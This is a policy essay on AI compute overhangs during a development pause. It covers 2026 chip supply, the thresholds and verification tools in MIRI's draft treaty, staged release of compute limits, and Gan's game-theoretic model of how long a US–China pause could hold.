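RobertM starts by presuming that the direct effect of a pause, more time, outweighs an indirect one. If superintelligence would have arrived during the pause, the pause has gained time. Otherwise, the overhang does harm only if companies use it up in less time than a slow takeoff would have lasted.

His point makes it possible to quantify the tradeoff between time before takeoff and time during it. Suppose takeoff would last 24 months without a pause, but after a three-year pause companies would make the same progress in six. The pause adds 36 months before takeoff and removes 18 months of takeoff, so it is worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than two earlier months. If companies instead need 18 months to use the overhang, the pause removes only six months of takeoff, and is worthwhile unless each of those is worth more than six earlier months.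 RobertM thinks companies would have trouble using a large overhang within months, because many parts of the work have to happen in sequence.

Commenters thought he had overestimated how much a pause would reduce investment, and therefore how much it would shrink the overhang. They argued that people also buy chips for games and to run existing models, and that chipmakers' commitments would keep hardware research going for a few years. One doubted that a pause would discourage anyone from joining the field unless people expected it to last well beyond five years.

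RobertM and a commenter also disagreed about what the hardware shortage at the time implied. RobertM took it as strong evidence against a sudden jump, because chipmakers who were cautious during a boom would be even more cautious when their biggest customers stopped growing. The commenter drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if companies are limited by a lack of chips, three years of accumulated chips would remove that limit. Both can be right, because a shortage makes each stored chip more useful but doesn't guarantee that anyone will make chips to store.

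Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dispute that using up all the chips keeps progress slow. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, but too fast by evolutionary standards for other animals to adapt. An AI that used nearly all the chips might likewise cross a threshold and soon need far fewer. Even if it didn't, every large training run frees hardware when it ends, and early scaling doesn't prevent that hardware from being used to run many copies of the new AI.

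The example from evolution shows that gradual changes can have abrupt results, but we can't infer from it how many months an AI would take to cross a threshold. The point about freed hardware is stronger because it relies only on ordinary arithmetic, as the GPT-4 figures show. Neither point shows that spare chips are harmless, since a better algorithm would still have more machines to run on.

Their other objection is that alignment research needs serial effort, steps that people must take one after another, and that building more AIs sooner doesn't supply it. Defenders of early scaling would answer, as Hadshar and Lieberum did, that these steps are worth more when people have powerful models to study. Stein-Perlman, who favours slower progress, agrees and sees this as a reason to avoid a sudden jump after a pause.

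### The supply of compute at the end of 2026

The world's AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates. By January 2026 the total had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Second Thoughts puts the growth since the beginning of 2022 at a thousandfold, but Epoch AI's rate implies nearer 200-fold by the spring of 2026, and about 500-fold even at the top of its estimated range.

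Growth has since slowed. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that new capacity was doubling every nine months. They also found signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

In the spring, companies could not get enough chips. Renting an H100 cost about 30% more in April than in November, the Hindustan Times article reports. Anthropic was limiting access to its models at busy times, and OpenAI had closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power. The three big makers of memory chips had sold most of their 2026 supply. Five large cloud companies had tripled their capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion, while their hardware suppliers had increased theirs by only 50%.

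A chip shortage is consistent with the early-scaling argument's claim that little compute stands idle. But chips that are busy serving customers still count towards an overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense if a company could quickly move them to a much larger training run. Chips can therefore be scarce even when companies could be training larger models than they are.

By late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", meaning a commercial surplus. SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. An index of actual rental deals showed Nvidia's B300 down 24% since mid-October and its B200 down about 9% since early November. At one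 trading event for chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which cites The Information's reporting.

These prices cover a small part of the market, because companies rent most chips under private long-term contracts. By Parekh's figures, the rent for a B200 had also risen 48% since late August, so November's fall was comparatively small. Parekh writes that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips, but CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) notes that neither company has confirmed this. Analysts at New Street Research, also cited by CafeF, think SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what large customers already paid.

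Nvidia's accounts show no slump. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its third fiscal quarter, up 110% in a year. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But the quarter ended on 25 October, before most of the reported fall in rents, and sales figures include any chips that customers have bought but have nowhere to plug in.

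The evidence that construction is slowing is firmer. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) warned that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could be delayed, and in the autumn ServerNews gave a range of 30% to 50%. Cancellations doubled, and developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). On 3 November, American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes November's fall in technology shares mainly to doubts about profits. It cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

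It is uncertain whether this is a lasting slump. Khanna (2026), in *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, expects the build-out to continue, but more slowly and at greater cost. Microsoft has left some projects run by newer data-centre companies. But UDN's *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes computing power as scarce and says that Anthropic and Google are buying more of it from such companies.

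### Why a building slump shrinks a future overhang

Companies can keep buying chips under a cap on training. A slump in construction reduces the number of chips they will have when the cap ends, and it requires no treaty or inspections. If available compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-year pause leaves an overhang of about 16-fold. If growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the overhang is about 3.4-fold. Companies could not quickly make up the difference after the pause, because they would first need new factories, power connections and buildings.

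In 2026, doubts about future revenue made investors more cautious within weeks, much as RobertM would expect a pause to do. But Nvidia's commitments run for years, and it expects to take delivery of $203 billion of supplies in its 2028 fiscal year alone. A pause that began now would therefore start with several years of chips already on the way, as RobertM's commenters argued.

A slump could enlarge the overhang for a while, because unsold servers and falling rents make it cheaper to assemble a large cluster at short notice. MacCarthy and Klaus hope that companies will respond to slower building by spending less on training new models and more on running existing ones. If companies did so while their chips kept arriving, the gap between the models they were training and the models they could train would widen, as it would under a cap. The gap would shrink only if companies' use of chips for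 training grew faster than their supply of chips.

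## What tools could contain an overhang?

Even if construction slows, a cap on training will leave companies with chips that could support larger runs than the cap allows. To contain that overhang, governments have to prevent the forbidden runs and later decide how to permit larger ones. Chip tracking lets them measure the overhang's size and location. A training threshold keeps the overhang unused but lets it grow. Inspectors can monitor what the chips are doing to confirm that nobody has begun to use it, and staged scaling releases it gradually. Governments need both tracking and a threshold, because tracking doesn't prevent training and a threshold is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are.

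### A draft treaty

One detailed plan for combining these tools comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The outline matches the controls that Barnett assumes, and the treaty adds specific limits on training:

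| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

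Governments can't recall models that developers have already published, but the last rule would prevent large improvements to them.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's threshold below the size of training runs companies were already doing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They argue that nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous, and that methods will probably have improved by the time a treaty takes effect.

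A ban this low creates an overhang immediately. Suppose the largest run that companies can afford is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then create a 500-fold overhang. If their computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the overhang would be nearly 8,000-fold after three years. The treaty would slow that growth, since it also bans research into better AI chips and allows the United States and China to limit chip production. But Scher and colleagues still rely on containment much more than someone who wanted to freeze training at its current size would.

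If containment failed, a country could use the overhang quickly. By their figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under three hours. At the same speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 58 days. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but one that meant to build superintelligence might start training without doing either. Other countries could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes on its data centres, but they would have to notice within weeks for any of this to work.

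### Finding the chips

Under the treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

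Authorities would start with the largest clusters, monitoring those with more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, those with more than 1,000 within ten days and those with more than 100 within a hundred days. The rest would take up to two years. The treaty gives countries 120 days for all clusters, which looks optimistic given the researchers' own schedule. Because most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, governments would locate most of the overhang early.

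An H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them is hard to hide from satellites, which can detect its power lines and waste heat. To find smaller clusters, officials would need sales records, interviews with technicians and visits to suspicious buildings, and below about 100 chips the search may become quite difficult. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a site that size, if someone could gather them in one place.

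Old chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because training a dangerous model in secret takes a certain number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the world's total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of looking for secret data centres, partly because better methods will let many separate sites train a model together.

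New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

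Most chips would still be running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. One way is for the operator of a data centre to declare every job and for inspectors to rerun some of the jobs to check the declarations. The site passes if the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned training run.

These accounts have to be more exact when the threshold is lower. Since 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under three hours, inspectors would have to explain all but about 0.03% of the chips' time over a year. To rule out a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they could leave about 16% unexplained. MIRI's low threshold leaves a larger margin against dangerous models, but it makes compliance much harder to verify by accounting for chip time.

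Slower connections between chips might instead help contain an overhang. Chips need to exchange much more data to train a model together than to answer questions in text. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly within the group but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. Each group could run a model, but the groups could not efficiently train one together. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

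Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, are less hopeful, because researchers at Google DeepMind have since trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would put more of the control inside the chips. Each chip would be licensed for a fixed number of operations and would stop, or slow down severely, when it had used them up. Its owner would then need a new licence from a regulator, who could refuse.

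Licences would affect an overhang more directly than inspections, because a thief or a government that seized a stockpile of chips could not use them for long. There is a commercial precedent in Intel's server processors, some of which have features that customers can activate later. But a government with enough money and expertise could probably defeat a licence enforced only by the chip's firmware (its built-in software). Al Ramiah and colleagues would prefer to seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that supervises it, a design called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). Even then, regulators would need a way to add up the work of many chips, because a large run consists of many small pieces.

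MIRI wants governments to gather the chips first and then station people beside them. The Pause Button would instead leave chips where they are, record their owners in an international registry, and require cloud companies to check who is renting large amounts of compute. This plan is less intrusive, but it depends on unfinished technology. The table shows how ready the main tools are.

| Tool | Use against an overhang | State of development |
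|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras, satellite images and sales records | Locate chips and confirm that they stay in place or switched off | Available now |
| Export controls | Keep chips away from some buyers | In force in several countries |
| Nvidia's "confidential computing" | Lets inspectors test a model without copying it | Early version exists, probably not secure against a powerful state |
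| Slower connections between chips | Allow models to run but hinder training | Proposed, with less than a year of research needed |
| Licences enforced by firmware | Stop chips that lack a regulator's approval | Proposed, with about a year of research needed |
| Data centres trusted by rival states | Rerun declared jobs without leaking secrets | Proposed |
| FlexHEG | Counts operations and stops a run at the limit | Concept, with estimates from under two years to several years |

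The time estimates are researchers' guesses from 2024 and 2025, and most assume that the work is funded. A 2024 estimate was that good versions of controls built into chips were two to five years away. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on them since that estimate.

Governments therefore can't yet monitor chips remotely with any confidence, but they could send inspectors to large data centres now. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the treaty would require the operator to switch them off. This would be costly, but it wouldn't require new technology.

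### Why running a model is harder to police

Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains its successor. Limits on cluster size do little to control who runs it. The sixteen H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored are a very small cluster for training but may be plenty for running a model.

Permitted and forbidden uses of a model also look alike to an outside inspector. An AI summarising medical papers and one helping to design a weapon may use the same chips in the same way, so the inspector would have to know what people were asking the AI to do. Some AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons. But few governments would let a rival's inspectors read everything their officials typed, and armies and intelligence agencies may refuse any monitoring.

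Inspectors would also have to find every copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart think the best hope is to secure the model's weights so well that they never leave one data centre, and to watch that data centre closely. That can't work once the developer has published the weights.

MIRI's treaty avoids most of these problems by assuming that governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. A year later, results from Chen and colleagues' automated researchers made it riskier to assume that chips running only existing models are harmless. If AI systems can find better ways to train AI, companies could use the models they are allowed to run to undermine the limit on training.

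### How better methods wear down a threshold

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, a 10²⁴ run will match today's 5 × 10²⁶ run after

ln(500) / ln(*r*) years.

The table gives the result for several rates, including 3-fold and 60-fold, the ends of the range Barnett cites. The last column shows how low regulators would have to set the threshold after three years to keep permitted models at the same level of ability.

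| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches today's 5 × 10²⁶ | Equivalent threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15.3 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

Governments have time to adjust if the threshold falls 3-fold a year, but if it falls 60-fold, a single H100 could complete a run at the new threshold in under an hour and a half, and governments would have no practical way to monitor every machine capable of it.

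These figures assume that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. Stein-Perlman noted that some improvements work only at larger scales, so a low threshold may last longer than the table suggests. But progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about 7-fold by itself, which is nearly two years of progress at the 3-fold rate.

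Automated research could be faster still. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a million-fold gain in "effective compute" during the first year after AIs take over all of a company's AI research. (Effective compute measures how much more computing a developer would have needed to get the same result without better methods.) At a steady pace, a gain that large would close a 500-fold gap in about five and a half months. But the guess is for a company going as fast as it can, so it doesn't apply to one that obeys a research ban.

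MIRI's proposed treaty would ban research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips, while allowing applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. They concede that a small group working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect, but an imperfect ban can still help. If it slowed progress from 3-fold a year to 1.5-fold, the threshold would last fifteen years instead of less than six.

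Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. Their tools don't include research restrictions, so they interfere less with science, but the panel would always be reacting to a model that someone had already trained.

MIRI's treaty also allows the threshold to change. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower the threshold immediately for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. Scher and colleagues value this rule because neither country could loosen the limits alone, but it also means that either country could keep an outdated threshold in place by refusing to lower it.

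Gloor argued that governments can't wait until AI is obviously one step from danger and then hold it there, because methods keep improving under a cap. If they want more time at that point, they have to slow down somewhat earlier.

### Releasing an overhang in steps

Cleo Nardo proposed a rising limit in March 2023, in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so the largest permitted run would grow by 58% a year and double about every eighteen months. Nardo started the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, which gives

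log₁₀(ceiling) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022).

The ceiling for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it doesn't reach 10²⁶ until 2032. Nardo chose a starting date in the past so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying negotiations. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but under this schedule it would have been delayed until 2029. A commenter thought this would make the plan unacceptable to everyone who hadn't already trained such a model.

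Nardo's ceiling, doubling every eighteen months, would take nine years to release the 64-fold overhang in the earlier example of a three-year pause, and researchers would have time to study each size of model before the next. But nine years is enough only if the largest training run companies can afford stops growing. If it kept growing fourfold a year, as in that example, the gap between it and the ceiling would widen about 2.5-fold every year. Even if it only doubled every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, closing the gap would take about 36 years.

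One commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post *0.2 OOMs/year target* similarly argued that a ceiling that rises no faster than the supply of computing leaves a permanent overhang, which makes it relatively easy for one developer to rush ahead of everyone else. He suggested slowing growth from its current rate while still closing the gap gradually. Another commenter replied that stopping people from exploiting an overhang might be easier than solving alignment in a hurry. This is the central assumption of the case for containment, but neither commenter had evidence about how hard stopping people would be.

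Nardo also wanted the limit to account for better methods. If a discovery halves the compute needed for a given result, a run that uses it counts double. The ceiling rises 1.58-fold a year, so if methods improve 3-fold a year, the number of operations a company may actually perform has to fall by almost half every year. If regulators ignored better methods and doubled the limit every eighteen months, methods would add a further 5-fold gain to each doubling, and effective compute would rise about tenfold at each step.

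Nardo named a rate but no regulator and no test. Combined with suggestions from Gloor, the two treaty plans and the LessWrong comments, it could become a procedure like this:

1. A regulator sets a ceiling, and developers train up to it while inspectors watch.
2. Independent experts test the new models for dangerous abilities. They also compare the models' benchmark scores with the compute used, to estimate how far methods have improved.
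3. If the results are good, a commission raises the ceiling by a fixed amount, such as a doubling, minus whatever better methods have already added.
4. If the results are bad or unclear, the ceiling stays where it is or comes down.

Gloor would let the commission give larger allowances to companies with a strong safety record, which would reward caution but also give every company a reason to lobby the commission. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would both have to approve any lasting increase in the ceiling. That makes a sudden release less likely while the treaty holds, but it could also keep the ceiling in place for so long that one country leaves, and the overhang would be larger by then.

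The evidence is the weakest part of the procedure. Tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and good results at one size don't prove that a model twice as large will be safe. Scher and colleagues therefore want much more than passing test results before anyone lifts the restrictions, including years of successes in alignment research. A regulator who accepted weaker evidence would have to compensate with smaller steps and longer waits between them.

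Lowering the ceiling again would not remove a model that had alarmed the regulators. Each increase is therefore safer if developers must keep new models in secure data centres until the tests are complete.

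## How long can a pause hold while compute keeps growing?

A ceiling that two rival countries share, as under MIRI's treaty, lasts only while each trusts the other not to train in secret. An overhang makes that trust harder to maintain over time, because a country that cheats in the third year of a pause has far more computing power than it had in the first. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI and calculates how long both would still find it worthwhile to comply.

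### How a six-month lead lasts twelve months

One country in the model, the leader, has just built an AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers. The other, the follower, is six months behind. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months in both countries. Quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, so each country's research speed doubles every year.

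The follower does some research of its own, but most of its progress comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge it picks up from the leader. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms that Americans discovered. In Gan's main example, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast while the follower is far behind and slows as the gap shrinks.

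A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the leader is six units ahead and the follower advances one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. It gains 0.6 units a month once it has closed half the gap, and only 0.2 just before it draws level. A follower whose own research adds *a* units a month, and that closes a share δ of the gap *G* each month, catches a stationary leader in

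t = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. With these numbers δ is 0.8/6 and *t* is about 12.

The twelve months are an input to Gan's model. AI Futures Project estimated that the United States is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan took a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time as targets and calculated that, for both to be true, 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share. Evidence on the lead itself is also indirect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that open models trail the leading closed models by four months, and many of the best open models are Chinese.

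### Why the same lead buys less time later

Under the agreement, both countries stop research on capabilities and continue research on safety. The follower must also stop adopting the leader's methods, since diffusion would otherwise close the gap without any cheating. If both comply, the follower is as far behind after two years as on the first day. But by then it has 16 times as much compute and four times the research capacity, so a secret project would close the gap much sooner.

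The time the leader has to discover such a project and respond before the follower draws level is the *response window*. Gan calculates how it shrinks:

| Months into the pause when the follower starts cheating | Months until it draws level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The simplified version gives similar results. The follower's own research rises from 0.2 units a month to 0.4 after one year and 0.8 after two, so the follower's catch-up time falls to 8.2 months and then 5.2. Catch-up time shrinks more slowly than research capacity grows because extra compute doesn't speed up diffusion.

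An inspection system that discovered a secret project within ten months would therefore be fast enough when the pause began but too slow a year later. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* suggests stopping AI development at a level based on how long a skilled team would need to break out, instead of at a fixed cap on chips or capability. If Gan is right, a level chosen this way becomes less safe as compute grows, and governments can't make existing models less capable.

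### When complying pays

Gan assigns each country a payoff for every way the agreement could go:

| What happens | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The country cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both comply | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | S | 0.6 |

These numbers combine the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the value of surviving, the value of strategic control and the costs of developing AI or delaying it. Survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4, and the two countries share control equally unless one gets away with cheating. If both comply, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and the delay costs 0.2, so

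C = 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5.

If both race, the risk is 40% and development costs 0.8, so R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, and both end up racing. Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating can restart its own research. Let *m* be the rate, in discoveries per month, at which inspectors would detect a secret project, and *w* the response window. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). A cheat then receives T, but if inspectors do find the project in time, the rival restarts and the cheat receives R. Complying is at least as good when

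C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The quantity ξ measures the temptation to cheat and equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, in the example. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Each country also pays η for every unit of monitoring, and it will join only if what remains is better than a race. That sets a maximum of (C − R)/η. An agreement is possible, in Gan's term "supportable", when some level of monitoring is both sufficient and affordable:

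ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will pay for monitoring that yields more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, discoveries a month. Once the window is shorter than ηξ/(C − R), which is 6.89 months, no level of monitoring both deters cheating and is worth paying for. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. At month 18, complying and paying for enough monitoring still leaves each country with 1.04, slightly more than the 1.0 it gets from racing. At month 24 it leaves only 0.70, so neither government would pay for inspectors even though they could still deter cheating.

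An agreement can also fail when Gan's condition is met. The condition makes cooperation possible, but if each country expects the other to race, each country's best choice is still to race.

The condition can also hold when most attempts to cheat would succeed. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a follower has a 32% chance of discovering its project in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If both countries paid for as much monitoring as they were willing to, the chance of timely discovery would rise to 49%. A leader that insisted on a 90% chance would need more than three times as much monitoring as the two countries would be willing to pay for.

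### What moves the date

Gan tests how the last supportable month changes when he varies one feature of the example at a time:

| Change | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
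| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, and a project started after that wouldn't catch up before the scheduled restart.

In the main example, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. An agreement could require the follower to match the leader's productivity, which would cut the modelled risk remaining after a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs. Complying then becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is long enough. The requirement still lengthens the agreement as long as verifying it raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

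A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, because it wouldn't depend on diffusion. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

The follower in the main example may be unrealistically weak, since its own research progresses only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. If China used its share as productively as the United States uses its own, it would have about 37% of the American research capacity (the square root of 10/72). In Gan's nearest cases, which keep the six-month lag, the follower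 has 27% and 42% of the leader's capacity, and cooperation lasts until months 8.0 and 2.5 respectively. The comparison is crude, since neither country uses all its chips to develop leading models, but it suggests a much shorter agreement than the main example's 18.9 months.

However, refitting Gan's equations to the nine-month doubling that Epoch AI found in chip sales moves the last supportable month of a pause to about month 27.

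A fixed end date would help as well. A follower that began cheating at month 18.9 would draw level at about month 25.8, so a pause due to end at month 24 would be over before it caught up. On these numbers, a two-year pause could last to its scheduled end, although Gan doesn't calculate the payoffs for that case. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for developing AI safely. Waiting for those conditions to be met could be harder than completing the fixed period, because the response window would keep shrinking and the pause would have no end date. A five-year pause, as in AI Futures Project's Plan A, would need considerably better terms than those in Gan's main example.

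### How much danger would a pause remove?

In Gan's simulations, two countries racing at full speed have an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month mutual pause with safety research lowers this to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. The leader can lower the risk to 29% by pausing alone for 12 months, but if it pauses any longer, the follower overtakes it. An agreement therefore helps mainly by allowing a longer pause.

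These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when either country completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's project. Gan also tests a rule under which each country remains dangerous until it has completed its own takeoff. Under that rule, racing carries a 99% risk, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 79%. That is a reduction of 20 percentage points, compared with 73 under the first rule.

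Most of the inputs are guesses. AI Futures Project gave, "for the sake of example", a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed and about 40% if regulators limited the risk each company could create. Gan infers from these figures how well safety research works, treating the drop to 40% as the effect of a one-year pause. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. If alignment needs much more research than the model assumes, a pause of a given length would do less good.

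Gan's model also assumes away much of the dispute about overhangs by treating a faster takeoff as no more dangerous in itself. After a 24-month pause, the accumulated compute lets the leader complete its takeoff in 6.5 months instead of 18. After 36 months, it takes only 3.6. AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder" and warns of a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapses. In the model, the danger of training stronger models depends on how far capability rises, not how fast, and a shorter takeoff means less time exposed to powerful models. The drawback of a faster takeoff is that safety researchers have fewer months to work during it, and the model treats those months as no more productive than earlier ones.

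We can't use Gan's risk estimates to judge whether Hadshar and Lieberum were right to value those months more highly, because he holds the productivity of safety research constant in his calibration. His account of how an agreement weakens doesn't depend on that assumption.

### Does the threat to restart work?

How long a pause can hold depends as much on the payoffs as on the growth of compute. Gan says that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. He also sets the risk of catastrophe in the payoffs at 10% for cooperation and 40% for racing, while his own takeoff simulation gives 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With the simulated risks, the agreement doesn't work at first. A leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower. Safety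 research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4.

Lower risks don't solve the problem. If a single country's full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. For the agreement to last, governments have to fear a race enough to pay for monitoring but still be willing to start one.

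Gan also assumes that catching up with a paused leader is a decisive success. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out all 36 months, but then has nobody ahead of it to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and completes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. For cheating to be worth 3.2, the temporary lead must be valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for military advantage. If only the final result matters, the follower gains little by cheating, and its shrinking window is much weaker evidence of whether the agreement will hold.

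The leader could also cheat. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if that happens, even though the leader's growing compute could shorten that window. When Gan lets the window shrink, how long cooperation is supportable depends on how much progress the leader needs for a decisive breakout. If it needs as much as it would make in the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, cooperation is supportable only until month 12.4. If it must complete the whole takeoff, the limit stays at month 18.9.

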